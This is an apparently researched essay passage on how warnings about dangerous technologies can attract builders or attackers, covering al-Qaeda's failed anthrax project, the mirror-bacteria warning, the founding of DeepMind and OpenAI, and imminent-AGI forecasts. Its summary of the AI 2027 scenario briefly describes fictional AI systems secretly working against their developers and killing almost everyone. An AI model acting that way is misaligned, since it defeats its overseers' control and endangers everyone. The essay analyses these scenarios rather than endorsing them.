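The project began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The microbiologist whom al-Zawahiri recruited could not get the materials he needed and complained about money, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor had only a bachelor's degree, and fled when the Americans invaded in October 2001. Some analysts think al-Qaeda got further. An assessment reported in the Deccan Herald's *Al-Qaeda still determined to attack* credits it with a deliberate and sophisticated effort that had produced both a laboratory and a dangerous strain before September 2001. Either way, no attack came of it. (The FBI attributed the anthrax letters that killed five Americans that autumn to an American army scientist.)

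Al-Zawahiri had believed warnings that the weapons were easy to make. That forecast was wrong, at least for him, because his recruits found them hard to make, as Aum Shinrikyo had with far more money and better equipment. An official who stresses how easy a weapon is to make may get more money for defence, but also makes the weapon more attractive to an enemy who is choosing between several weapons. A warning that gave proper weight to the difficulties would probably have interested al-Zawahiri less.

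All of this evidence comes from one document, which survived because a reporter who needed a laptop bought the computer it was stored on. The document shows that the effect can happen but not how often, since other groups may have drawn the same lesson without leaving a record that anyone found.

### Mirror bacteria before the warning

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of all these molecules. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse all of the molecules at once.

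The idea that such an organism might be dangerous is more than thirty years old. In 1992 three biologists in California made a mirror-image version of a protein from HIV. *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, by McCarty and Moorhouse, recounts that two chemists at Purdue University, James Brewster and Michael Laskowski, responded with a letter pointing out that escaped mirror life would be immune to attack by ordinary life. They advised anyone who hoped to build it to prepare for trouble with the public, politicians and their own peers. *Wired* mentioned the danger again in 2010. Neither warning seems to have done much to discourage or encourage the work. Biologists thought the prospect too remote to worry about, and interest in making mirror organisms grew anyway.

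In February 2019, about thirty synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest daring projects to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were among their favourites. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told Ornes (2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). The group hoped to learn how life began and to make long-lasting drugs. Glass recalls that nobody there was an immunologist or a specialist in infectious disease. According to Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism*, about $4 million in grants followed. Public funders in China and Germany also supported work on mirror biology.

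### Private consultation, 2019 to 2024

The warnings eventually came from people outside this group. Open Philanthropy, an American foundation now called Coefficient Giving, had been compiling files on catastrophic biological risks, and someone on its staff suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019 it began funding biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt, a biotechnologist at MIT. As Esvelt read more, he grew more worried that mirror bacteria would escape the immune defences and natural predators that control ordinary bacteria.

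He did not publish his fears, but in February 2022 he described them over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping Relman would find the mistake. Relman couldn't, and took the question to ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he knew. Relman told Ornes that some part of the argument was new to each of them. By late 2023 the conversations had become an organised attempt to prove the hypothesis wrong. The participants included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the 2019 grant to work towards a mirror cell.

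Several of them changed their minds in the process. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at Pittsburgh, at first assumed that antibodies would deal with a mirror bacterium as they do with anything else, but then concluded that the immune system might never make them. Glass thought the danger could not be real until Relman and a colleague from Open Philanthropy visited him in early 2024 and went through the arguments. He said he started to feel ill because his own twenty years of work might lead to the catastrophe.

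In the second half of 2024 the group wrote its report and briefed the White House, the National Security Agency, American research funders, the United Nations and the governments of Britain and Singapore. Glass says they reached the Chinese government indirectly. He also briefed a security committee of synthetic biologists, under embargo, a few weeks before publication. "We were trying to not blindside anybody," he said. In the nearly three years between Esvelt's dinner with Relman and the public warning, the idea seems to have stayed among people who could test it or act on it.

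### Why the authors went public

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science* on 12 December, alongside a 299-page technical report. They wrote that they could not rule out mirror bacteria spreading through many ecosystems and fatally infecting a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. The 38 signatories included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. Some had hoped to build mirror bacteria, and most were at first sceptical of the risks. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling new evidence shows them to be safe, and they asked funders not to support such work. They wanted research on mirror molecules for medicine to continue freely.

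They forecast that the ability to create mirror life was "likely at least a decade away" and would need large investments and major advances. *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, in The Scientist, reports researchers' estimates of ten to thirty years and about half a billion dollars. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives ten to fifty years. Jack Szostak, one of the two laureates, told its author that the timing depends on how many steps turn out to be hard, and "if there are only a few hard parts, who knows?"

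The *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* publicises a weapon-like danger long before anyone can create it. The report acknowledges that publication draws attention to a potentially destructive development, and that this is not always the best way to deal with a threat, but it gives two reasons for publishing in this case.

Those who warned about mirror bacteria expected well-meaning scientists to build them if nobody objected. Academics wanted to do so, and several funders had paid for early steps. A researcher might also make the bacteria more dangerous while trying to help them grow in the laboratory. A warning has to reach researchers and funders in many countries, as well as students who have not yet chosen a field.

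Their other reason concerns people who want to do harm. The report estimates that succeeding within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists, a large budget and unrestricted access to specialised suppliers. A terrorist group has none of these, so for now it can do very little with the warning. It could succeed only if legitimate laboratories first developed the difficult parts. The authors preferred to start persuading those laboratories to stop while the work was still very difficult, hoping to keep it that way for everyone else.

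One weakness of this argument is that the warning will outlast the conditions that made it safe. Anyone can still read the report in 2045, when equipment will be cheaper and biologists will know more. The report proposes keeping the barrier high by leaving certain components undeveloped and monitoring sales of key materials, but both measures require decades of cooperation. At least one signatory, George Church of Harvard, seems less confident about the barrier. He told Harvard Magazine, as Zadeh reports, that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start from the published literature and "run with it". If he is right, publication gave away more than the report assumes, and his remark added to the problem by drawing attention to it.

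The authors wanted their forecast to be self-defeating. They predicted that scientists would create mirror bacteria if research continued on its present course, and published the prediction to change that course. This will make the forecast hard to judge. If mirror bacteria still don't exist in 2055, the signatories can say that the warning worked, and sceptics can say that the organism was never feasible.

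### After December 2024

The clearest change is among the researchers who had wanted to build mirror cells. One of them, Adamala, now campaigns against such cells. "We have time for the conversation," she told the Guardian, as quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). Two of the 38 authors note in Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* that scientists rarely warn against a technology that some of them had spent years working towards.

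Publication did not cause most of these conversions, though. Colleagues persuaded Adamala and Glass in private, months before the article appeared, by taking them through the evidence. The article did bring in institutions. By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for rules to prevent the creation of mirror life. In June more than 150 people met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, according to Particle.news' *Scientists Renew Push to Ban 'Mirror Life' Research After New Warning*. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation announced that it would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe, and UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

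Richard Lenski, a signatory, made the case at an event of the US National Academies. In his slides, titled *Mirror Bacteria Pose Unique and Extreme Risks*, he discloses that he is an unpaid adviser to the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which was set up with money from Open Philanthropy, Sloan and others to coordinate work on the risk. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board asked scientists to define clear red lines well before the technology becomes feasible. These recommendations and funding policies do not bind a laboratory that has its own money.

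Some of the attention has gone into defence. The *Science* article called for ways to detect mirror bacteria without building them. In November 2026, Nield reported in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that scientists may now have such a method.

The wider public hardly reacted. The bioethicist Laurie Zoloth, who had heard Glass's embargoed briefing, told Zadeh that she had expected an outcry and was shocked when nobody really noticed. In October 2025 Adamala spoke at a large synthetic biology gathering in Paris, where a quick poll found that most of the audience had heard little or nothing about mirror life. A small public reaction is less likely to attract someone like al-Zawahiri. But many people at that gathering were young biologists, whom the authors most needed to reach.

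### Scientists who disagree

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, says that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science", and objects to restricting today's research because of them. His laboratory has spent a decade working towards a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, in order to produce drugs. Adamala and others would set the limit at the mirror ribosome, because they think the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Glass told Zadeh that if Zhu succeeds, "the 10-30 year timelines change".

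Zhu has the most to lose from a ban, but that doesn't make him wrong. The dispute is partly about a forecast of how much work would remain once the ribosome existed. If a great deal would remain, Zhu's research is useful and nearly harmless. If little would remain, his laboratory could unintentionally bring mirror life closer, which is the route that most worried the authors.

Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas doubts that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. He argues that they would do badly in nature, competing with well-adapted organisms for food they mostly couldn't use. The signatories reply that some nutrients have no handedness, and that a slow-growing population still expands if nothing kills it. Other critics point out that certain sugars already occur in both mirror-image forms, even in disease-causing microbes, and that the immune system recognises both. They want experiments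 with mirror molecules to reduce the uncertainty. The *Science* article also recommends studying how such molecules interact with the immune system, so the two sides disagree less about this research than their language suggests.

Ellington also objects to warning so early. "I worry that we're talking about this 25 years in advance," he said, and asked what else such caution would prevent. Alexander Titus, a member of a US national commission on biotechnology, fears that mirror life draws attention away from real and measurable threats, and that the field is becoming "the boy who cried wolf". Zadeh attributes the priority given to mirror life to the outlook of its main funder, because people who care about all future generations will spend heavily to avoid even an unlikely extinction. Biosecurity specialists may still benefit from the publicity. One reader of the funder's announcement pointed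 out that these specialists usually keep their worst fears secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the field deserves support, and that mirror life gives them an example they can discuss openly.

### Two audiences

So far the attention has almost certainly drawn more people away from mirror bacteria than towards them. Several leading researchers have given up the goal and at least one large funder has ruled it out, while nobody has announced a new attempt. But a group that wanted mirror bacteria as a weapon would not announce it, and the warning about mirror life is only two years old, so such an effort might not have come to light yet. Al-Zawahiri wrote his memo seventeen months after Cohen's broadcast, and people outside al-Qaeda saw it only two and a half years later, as a result of a war.

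Counting the people who stop or start such work is also the wrong measure if a single determined group can do the damage without the help of those who stopped. The two warnings differ most in whether a small group could act on them. Cohen's audience included people who could afford to try what he described, or thought they could, and al-Qaeda started with at most $4,000. The estimated half a billion dollars for a mirror microbe is more than 100,000 times as much. A state could pay it, although a weapon that nobody can confine would threaten the state's own people and crops.

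The scientists who might build mirror bacteria are also unusually easy to persuade. None of them wants to cause an epidemic. They know one another, depend on a small number of funders and journals, and can get most of the medical benefits from mirror molecules without making a living cell. A biologist who gives up mirror cells also has no reason to think that a rival is a few weeks from success. In 1939, by contrast, Joliot's group in Paris turned down a pact to withhold results partly because they expected competitors to publish first. The call for restraint in 2024 was also more persuasive because the field's leaders were among those making it.

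McCarty and Moorhouse find encouragement in human cloning, which scientists and governments largely agreed not to pursue after the birth of Dolly the sheep. But in 2018 a single researcher, He Jiankui, produced the first gene-edited babies despite broad opposition among scientists. Filippa Lentzos, who studies biosecurity at King's College London, recalls that when the US government in 2017 lifted a three-year pause on funding certain dangerous virus experiments, a number of papers appeared at once, as if work had continued in the background. She thinks a halt on mirror life needs "something with teeth", and that funders and publishers are best placed to enforce it because researchers' careers depend on them. She told Zadeh that this would stop progress, or at least "legitimate progress".

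## Early warnings about superintelligence and the founding of AI companies, 2010 to 2016

Several people who became convinced that advanced AI was dangerous founded or funded companies to build it, whereas most of the biologists who became convinced that mirror bacteria were dangerous gave up trying to make them. Gregory says in *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence* that the people most worried about AI safety became the ones accelerating towards AGI. Many of those people have since described their motives in emails, in interviews or under oath, so we can check how much the warnings influenced their decisions.

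### What the warnings predicted

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build a superhuman AI. Within a few years he concluded that such a machine would be disastrous unless somebody first worked out how to give it the right goals. He and his colleagues expected an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves its own design, becomes better at finding further improvements, and soon far surpasses people. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who both worked at the institute, argued that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow. They wrote that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, but that a controlled one would bring enormous benefits.

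The forecast of "before 2100" was too vague to help an investor much with timing, but it was much more specific about how large the gains could be and how one project might capture them all. The economist Robin Hanson disputed the idea of a single winner in a 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, later published as a book. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could leap ahead of the rest of the world, while Hanson expected improvements to spread across many companies. Hanson opened by imagining a venture capitalist who hears a pitch from a company that plans to keep improving its own tools until it can dominate most industries. He noted that the possible gains are so large that even a tiny chance of success might tempt the investor.

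Bostrom brought these arguments to a much wider audience in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that the first superintelligent machine might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, that its goals could easily be incompatible with human survival, and that a race to build it would make developers less careful. He reported surveys in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, but he thought the experts put too little weight on later dates.

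### DeepMind's first investor

In 2010 Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist, and two colleagues in Britain, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, were looking for money to build AGI. *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), reports that all three had some connection to Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that he introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis and Thiel talked at a party in Thiel's San Francisco house. LittleSis, a database of influential people, places their meeting at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference, which Thiel helped to fund. Both accounts could be true, since Hassabis and Legg spoke at the summit that August. Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010* reports that the institute's president, Michael Vassar, was telling people there that they would either live forever or be killed by robots, along with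 everyone they loved.

Thiel's firm invested about $2.3 million in the new company, DeepMind. Blockworks, drawing on Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, reports that the firm got nearly half the company for that, which values DeepMind at about $5 million. A prominent AI researcher had told Hassabis that his idea was "just nonsense". The founders probably would not have sold so much for so little if other investors had been interested.

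The institute brought together the few rich people who took AGI seriously and the few researchers who wanted to build it, but it did not give the founders their goal. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. A commenter on *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Legg had received prize money from the institute and discussed its strategy on his blog. The commenter nevertheless thinks that Legg and Yudkowsky came from the same intellectual circle and that neither converted the other. Hassabis told the New York Times that he had prepared for a year to meet Thiel and planned to win him over by talking about chess, so he might have reached Thiel another way.

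Hassabis then passed the warning on to Elon Musk over lunch in about 2012. Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars partly as a refuge from dangers on Earth, and Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow the colonists there. Metz and colleagues write that Musk had not thought of this and was speechless, and that he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. This is an attention hazard on a very small scale, because a private warning that a technology might destroy humanity led one man to help fund it.

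### From *Superintelligence* to OpenAI

Musk had been worried about AI for about two years when he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The book gave him arguments and a reason to speak up about a concern he already had. The book's influence on Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, is easier to date. In a February 2015 essay, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and said Bostrom's book was the best thing he had seen on the subject.

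Three months later Altman emailed Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". The lawsuit between the two men and OpenAI's own disclosures have since made many of their emails public.

| Date in 2015 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Musk gives $10 million for research on AI safety |
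| 25 February | Altman publishes his essay and recommends *Superintelligence* |
| 25 May | Altman proposes an AI laboratory to Musk |
| 24 June | Altman sends an outline, and Musk replies "Agree on all" |
| July | Larry Page of Google and Musk quarrel about AI at Musk's birthday party, according to Metz and colleagues |
| 14 August | DeepMind's ethics board holds its first meeting, at Musk's company SpaceX |
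| 11 December | Altman, Musk and their co-founders announce OpenAI |

These dates cast doubt on Musk's testimony in April 2026 that OpenAI exists because Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life, as reported by Roytburg (2026) in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. If the New York Times has the right date for the quarrel, Musk had already agreed to Altman's outline by then, so the insult may have strengthened his resolve but can't have prompted the plan. He had also agreed to start a rival laboratory before he hosted the board that was supposed to keep DeepMind's technology safe.

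The emails contain plenty of concern about safety. Altman's June outline called safety a "first-class requirement", and in a November email that OpenAI later released, he proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. The emails also show race dynamics from the start. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and he told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talent. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers and asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

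In February 2016 Musk privately told his colleagues he thought the probability that DeepMind would create a "deep mind" would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years. He said it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", and a few days later warned that without the best people "we will get whipped by Deepmind". Allied physicists had overestimated Germany's bomb programme because they knew little about it, whereas Musk recommended overestimating DeepMind as a policy. A competitor that follows such a policy will race even when no rival is close behind.

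The founders had also heard the main objection to their plan. In January 2016 Musk forwarded an email from a critic who argued that sharing AI research openly could make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that the company could share less as it got closer to building AI, but that openness was the right strategy for now because it helped recruitment.

### What the court heard

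Musk sued Altman, OpenAI and others in 2024, accusing them of betraying the charity to which he had given $38 million. At the trial in 2026, he testified that he had wanted an open-source nonprofit as "some sort of counterpoint" to Google (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*, 2026). Altman testified that the founders felt no single person should control AGI and that they had refused to give Musk the control he wanted (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). Although the two men disagreed about almost everything that happened after 2016, both said they had founded OpenAI to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and their emails from 2015 support this.

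The trial did not test whether this had made the world safer. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, barred talk of human extinction in front of the jury. She said that plenty of people would not want to put humanity's future in Musk's hands either (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026, *Elon Musk's courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week*). In May, the jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

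Musk was franker outside court. In July he told the editor of The Economist that founding OpenAI had sped up the race, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). He said he had never anticipated that Anthropic would split from OpenAI. Musk had reasons to criticise OpenAI, since he runs a competitor and had just lost to OpenAI in court, but he was also admitting that his plan had failed by his own standard.

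### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". His reasons, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), were that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside the range of respectable ideas, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman added that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. A news feature reposted as *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) suggests that Altman was at least partly trolling Yudkowsky, who thought OpenAI would help to kill everyone.

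The claim about DeepMind has the strongest support. Metz and colleagues confirm the introduction to Thiel, and the LessWrong commenter notes that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the same account. Yudkowsky had no obvious motive to exaggerate his part in founding a company he considers dangerous. There is little evidence for the claim about OpenAI beyond Altman's word. Altman's 2015 emails to Musk are about Google, and the author he recommended that year was Bostrom, though Bostrom's book draws heavily on Yudkowsky's ideas. "More than anyone else" is hard to take literally because other people invented the methods that AI companies use.

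Yudkowsky does not seem to have answered the tweet directly, but elsewhere he has described the same events as a catastrophe. In remarks collected by Quotewise, he says that OpenAI came out of a conference about the risk of AI disaster. He calls this "basically the worst possible way of doing anything", because the founders were worrying about which elite would own AI when the danger was that nobody knew how to build it safely. According to Big Think, he told the journalist Ezra Klein that the day OpenAI launched was the day he realised humanity probably would not survive. The conference he mentioned was probably one in Puerto Rico in January 2015, which Musk attended, but the emails contain no evidence that the plan began there. Altman and Yudkowsky nevertheless agree that the warnings helped to create OpenAI, though they disagree about whether that was good.

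### Would the money have come anyway?

In autumn 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students at the University of Toronto showed that a neural network could recognise objects in photographs far better than earlier programs. It put the right label among its top five guesses about 85 per cent of the time, against 74 per cent for the runner-up in that year's main competition. They trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. According to Metz and colleagues, the Chinese company Baidu then offered the three men $12 million, so Hinton held an auction. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind took part, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. By the end of the year Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind, and Google eventually paid $650 million for it.

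These bidders had seen a program work, and they had photographs to sort, speech to transcribe and advertisements to sell, so none of them needed a warning about superintelligence to become interested. Page wanted DeepMind after seeing its software play Atari games. According to the LessWrong post *Book review*, on Mallaby's history, Thiel had backed DeepMind partly because the idea was unfashionable, and stopped investing by late 2012 because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds the second reason bizarre for 2012, but the auction suggests Thiel had a point.

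Yudkowsky's introduction could therefore have made a large difference to funding only from about 2010 to the end of 2012. In that time, DeepMind hired researchers and showed that one program could learn many games. Without Thiel's money, the company might have started two or three years later or not at all, and some of its staff would probably have gone to Google or Facebook. That could have delayed AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, about ten years earlier than most researchers expected. It would not have delayed the advance in image recognition.

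By the time Altman and Musk founded OpenAI, money for AI was no longer scarce, and the company mostly recruited people who were already in the field. Sutskever, one of Hinton's two students, had worked at Google since the auction. An internal email from February 2016 lists other companies' offers to OpenAI's recruits and candidates, including one from Facebook of about $1.25 million a year. These people would almost certainly have worked on AI anyway.

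OpenAI's largest contribution to the race came later, when it built giant language models and released ChatGPT. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind those models, in 2017, so it could have done the same. But it was slower to release a chatbot to the public, and Metz and colleagues describe it scrambling to catch up with ChatGPT. Another company moved even earlier than OpenAI. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot he had helped build. His new company, Character.AI, opened its own chatbot to the public two months before ChatGPT.

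On this evidence, the warnings had little effect on when companies began to spend heavily on AI, but they probably had a larger effect on what the companies were trying to build. Google and Facebook wanted better products, while DeepMind and OpenAI set out to build AGI from the start, when most researchers still found the subject embarrassing. The warnings described what AGI could offer and gave conscientious people a reason to build it. As a result, a race between laboratories that all believed in AGI may well have begun some years earlier than it otherwise would have.

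### Safety research, and people who did both

The warnings also created a field of research. TIME describes Yudkowsky as one of the founders of AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what their creators want. His institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked on the problem for years when almost nobody else did, though it later stopped publishing most of its results. The $10 million that Musk gave in January 2015 helped pay for 37 research projects, many of them at universities, but he gave OpenAI nearly four times as much.

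Some people defend the warnings by arguing that they also changed who led AI development. DeepMind's founders turned down a larger payout from Facebook because Mark Zuckerberg would not agree to a ban on military use and an independent ethics board. They gave up money for these conditions, so they probably meant them. If nobody had worried about AGI in 2010, the leading laboratories might have belonged to companies that never considered such conditions. But the conditions were weaker than they looked. Musk helped found a competitor within months of the ethics board's first meeting, and it soon had a commercial arm and Microsoft's backing.

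Many people both sped up AI and made it safer. Dario Amodei was at the dinner where Altman and Musk discussed the new laboratory. In 2016 he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which persuaded many machine-learning researchers that the subject was respectable. He later led the work on GPT-3. In 2017 he, Legg and others published a method for training AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour. They intended it to help control powerful AI, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT pleasant enough for millions of people to use.

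Some of the missing evidence is probably in company archives. Budget papers from Google, Facebook and Baidu for 2012 to 2016 would show whether managers increased spending because of Hinton's result or because a rival was aiming at AGI. Records of the investors who turned Hassabis down in 2010 would show how much depended on Thiel. Researchers could also trace the first hundred or so employees of DeepMind and OpenAI, and the recipients of the 2015 safety grants, to find out what other offers they had. Someone who left philosophy or physics for safety research added much more to the total effort than someone who moved from Google to OpenAI.

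An assessment of the warnings' effects should apply the same counterfactual to the AI race and to safety research. People who defend the warnings often say that the race would have happened anyway, but credit the warnings with all of the safety research. Even without the warnings, companies selling chatbots would have needed a way to make them follow instructions, and would probably have invented something like training on human judgements within a few years. Research on whether a future AI might deceive its makers had no commercial demand in 2015, so it depended far more on people who had read Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

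## Published forecasts of imminent AGI, 2024 to 2026

Before 2016, people who warned about superintelligence rarely gave dates that an investor could use. That changed when Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both left OpenAI, published long arguments that AGI might arrive in 2027, Aschenbrenner in June 2024 and Kokotajlo in April 2025. A few weeks before Kokotajlo's appeared, the evaluation group METR published a trend line that readers could use to work out their own dates. People have since used such forecasts to argue both for speeding up AI development and for stopping it.

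### *Situational Awareness* and its author's fund

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that, by his account, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and the company treated this as a leak. On 4 June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays in which he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

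Aschenbrenner estimated that developers used about three times as much computing each year to train their largest models, and that better methods made each unit of computing about three times as effective. Together these give roughly a tenfold gain every year, or 10,000-fold in four years. In the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, he wrote, models had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. He argued that another jump of that size could produce a machine able to do AI research, and that many copies of it would soon build something far more capable. The comparison with schoolchildren is the weak step in this argument, because no scaling law predicts progress in school years. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the claim of imminence rested on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny.

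In a summary published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), Aschenbrenner also predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and wrote that no start-up could handle superintelligence. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) listed among his main points a warning that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. He was both predicting a national project and arguing for one, and any official who believed his dates had a reason to help create it.

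Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund alongside his essays. The page that introduces them opens with "Virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI", which is both a forecast about technology and a reason to buy shares. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion. Its investors were paying Aschenbrenner to act on his forecast, so the forecast clearly attracted money, but it is much less clear that the money sped up AI. A fund that buys existing shares pays the previous owner, and helps the company only by making it slightly easier to raise capital later. The fund was also small compared with the more than $300 billion a year that the largest technology companies were by then spending, mostly on data centres. The fund gave him a financial interest in other people believing him, although he stood to lose money if he was wrong.

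### Did the commission draw on the essays?

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. The first, MeriTalk reported, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. According to *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, the recommendation made every AI policy researcher's phone light up at once.

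The resemblance to Aschenbrenner's essays, published only five months earlier, was obvious. Some people who worried about AI risk blamed their own community for producing him. Others pointed out that Ivanka Trump had shared the essays online, and thought that might matter more than the commission. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might run such a programme, says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years and that it reached the mainstream with Aschenbrenner. The same passage cites the commission but does not claim that the commissioners took the idea from him. Sam Altman had suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Elon Musk in 2015, so the analogy could have come from elsewhere.

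The best source on the recommendation's origin is Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues. In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), he said that everyone in the industry seemed to be heading for AGI, and that he had told the other commissioners to assume China would surprise them. He compared the plan with the Apollo programme and the original Manhattan Project, which had also worked through contracts with industry. He did not mention Aschenbrenner, but the published interview contains no question about where he got the idea. A link is therefore plausible but undocumented. Drafts of the recommendation or the commissioners' correspondence might show whether there was one.

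One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. But the commission's 793-page report offers no evidence that China had an AGI programme, and mentions AGI only where it recommends the American one. Officials in Washington had cited competition from Japan in much the same way in 1983. The report also calls OpenAI "a closed model", which suggests that nobody with technical knowledge checked the draft. The recommendation had little immediate effect in Congress. Axios reported in February 2025 that the commissioners were still circulating it while legislators were occupied with a budget bill.

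In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued that talk of a race is dangerous even if no race exists, because it makes caution and cooperation look like ways of losing and can persuade a rival to start racing. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and the United States built up its forces in response. The United States later learned that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles when the Americans had dozens.

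By the middle of 2026, China had shown no visible response to American talk of imminent AGI. Kokotajlo's team had predicted that by then the Chinese government would be merging its companies' AI research into a single national effort. In their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the team wrote that they would probably have heard if this had happened, but that they were not experts on China.

### *AI 2027*

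*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, describes the next few years as a dated story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems that are good at AI research, and each system helps to build the next. Early in 2026 its researchers make progress 50% faster than they would without AI. During 2027 the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything. A Chinese company is close behind, so OpenBrain's managers hesitate to stop when they find signs that their best system is working against them. The story has two endings: one in which they keep racing and AI kills almost everyone in 2030, and another in which they slow down and people stay in control.

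The team wrote the story one period at a time, then discarded that draft and started again. They ran about 25 exercises in which people played companies and governments, and collected comments from more than 100 readers. For the years up to 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing, methods and test scores. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the text to make it more entertaining.

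*AI 2027* says in a footnote that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. "We emphatically are not doing this", it says, adding that the authors hope the events in the story will not happen. But a forecast can fulfil itself even if its author doesn't want it to. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, told the journalist Jasmine Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025) that he was worried AI companies might put the scenario in their pitches to investors and cite it as a reason to cut corners on safety. He said this kept him up at night a bit.

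Kokotajlo gave two reasons for publishing anyway. He doubted that he made much difference to AI companies' fundraising, because companies that wanted to go faster would find another justification. He also thought people needed to know where AI was heading in order to change course. He compared keeping quiet to sitting on a bus that is heading for a cliff and telling the other passengers not to mention it, in case the driver accelerates. His first reason is easier to believe of managers than of investors. He said that many people at AI companies already expected something like his scenario, but an investor who had never heard of an intelligence explosion could have learned about it from him.

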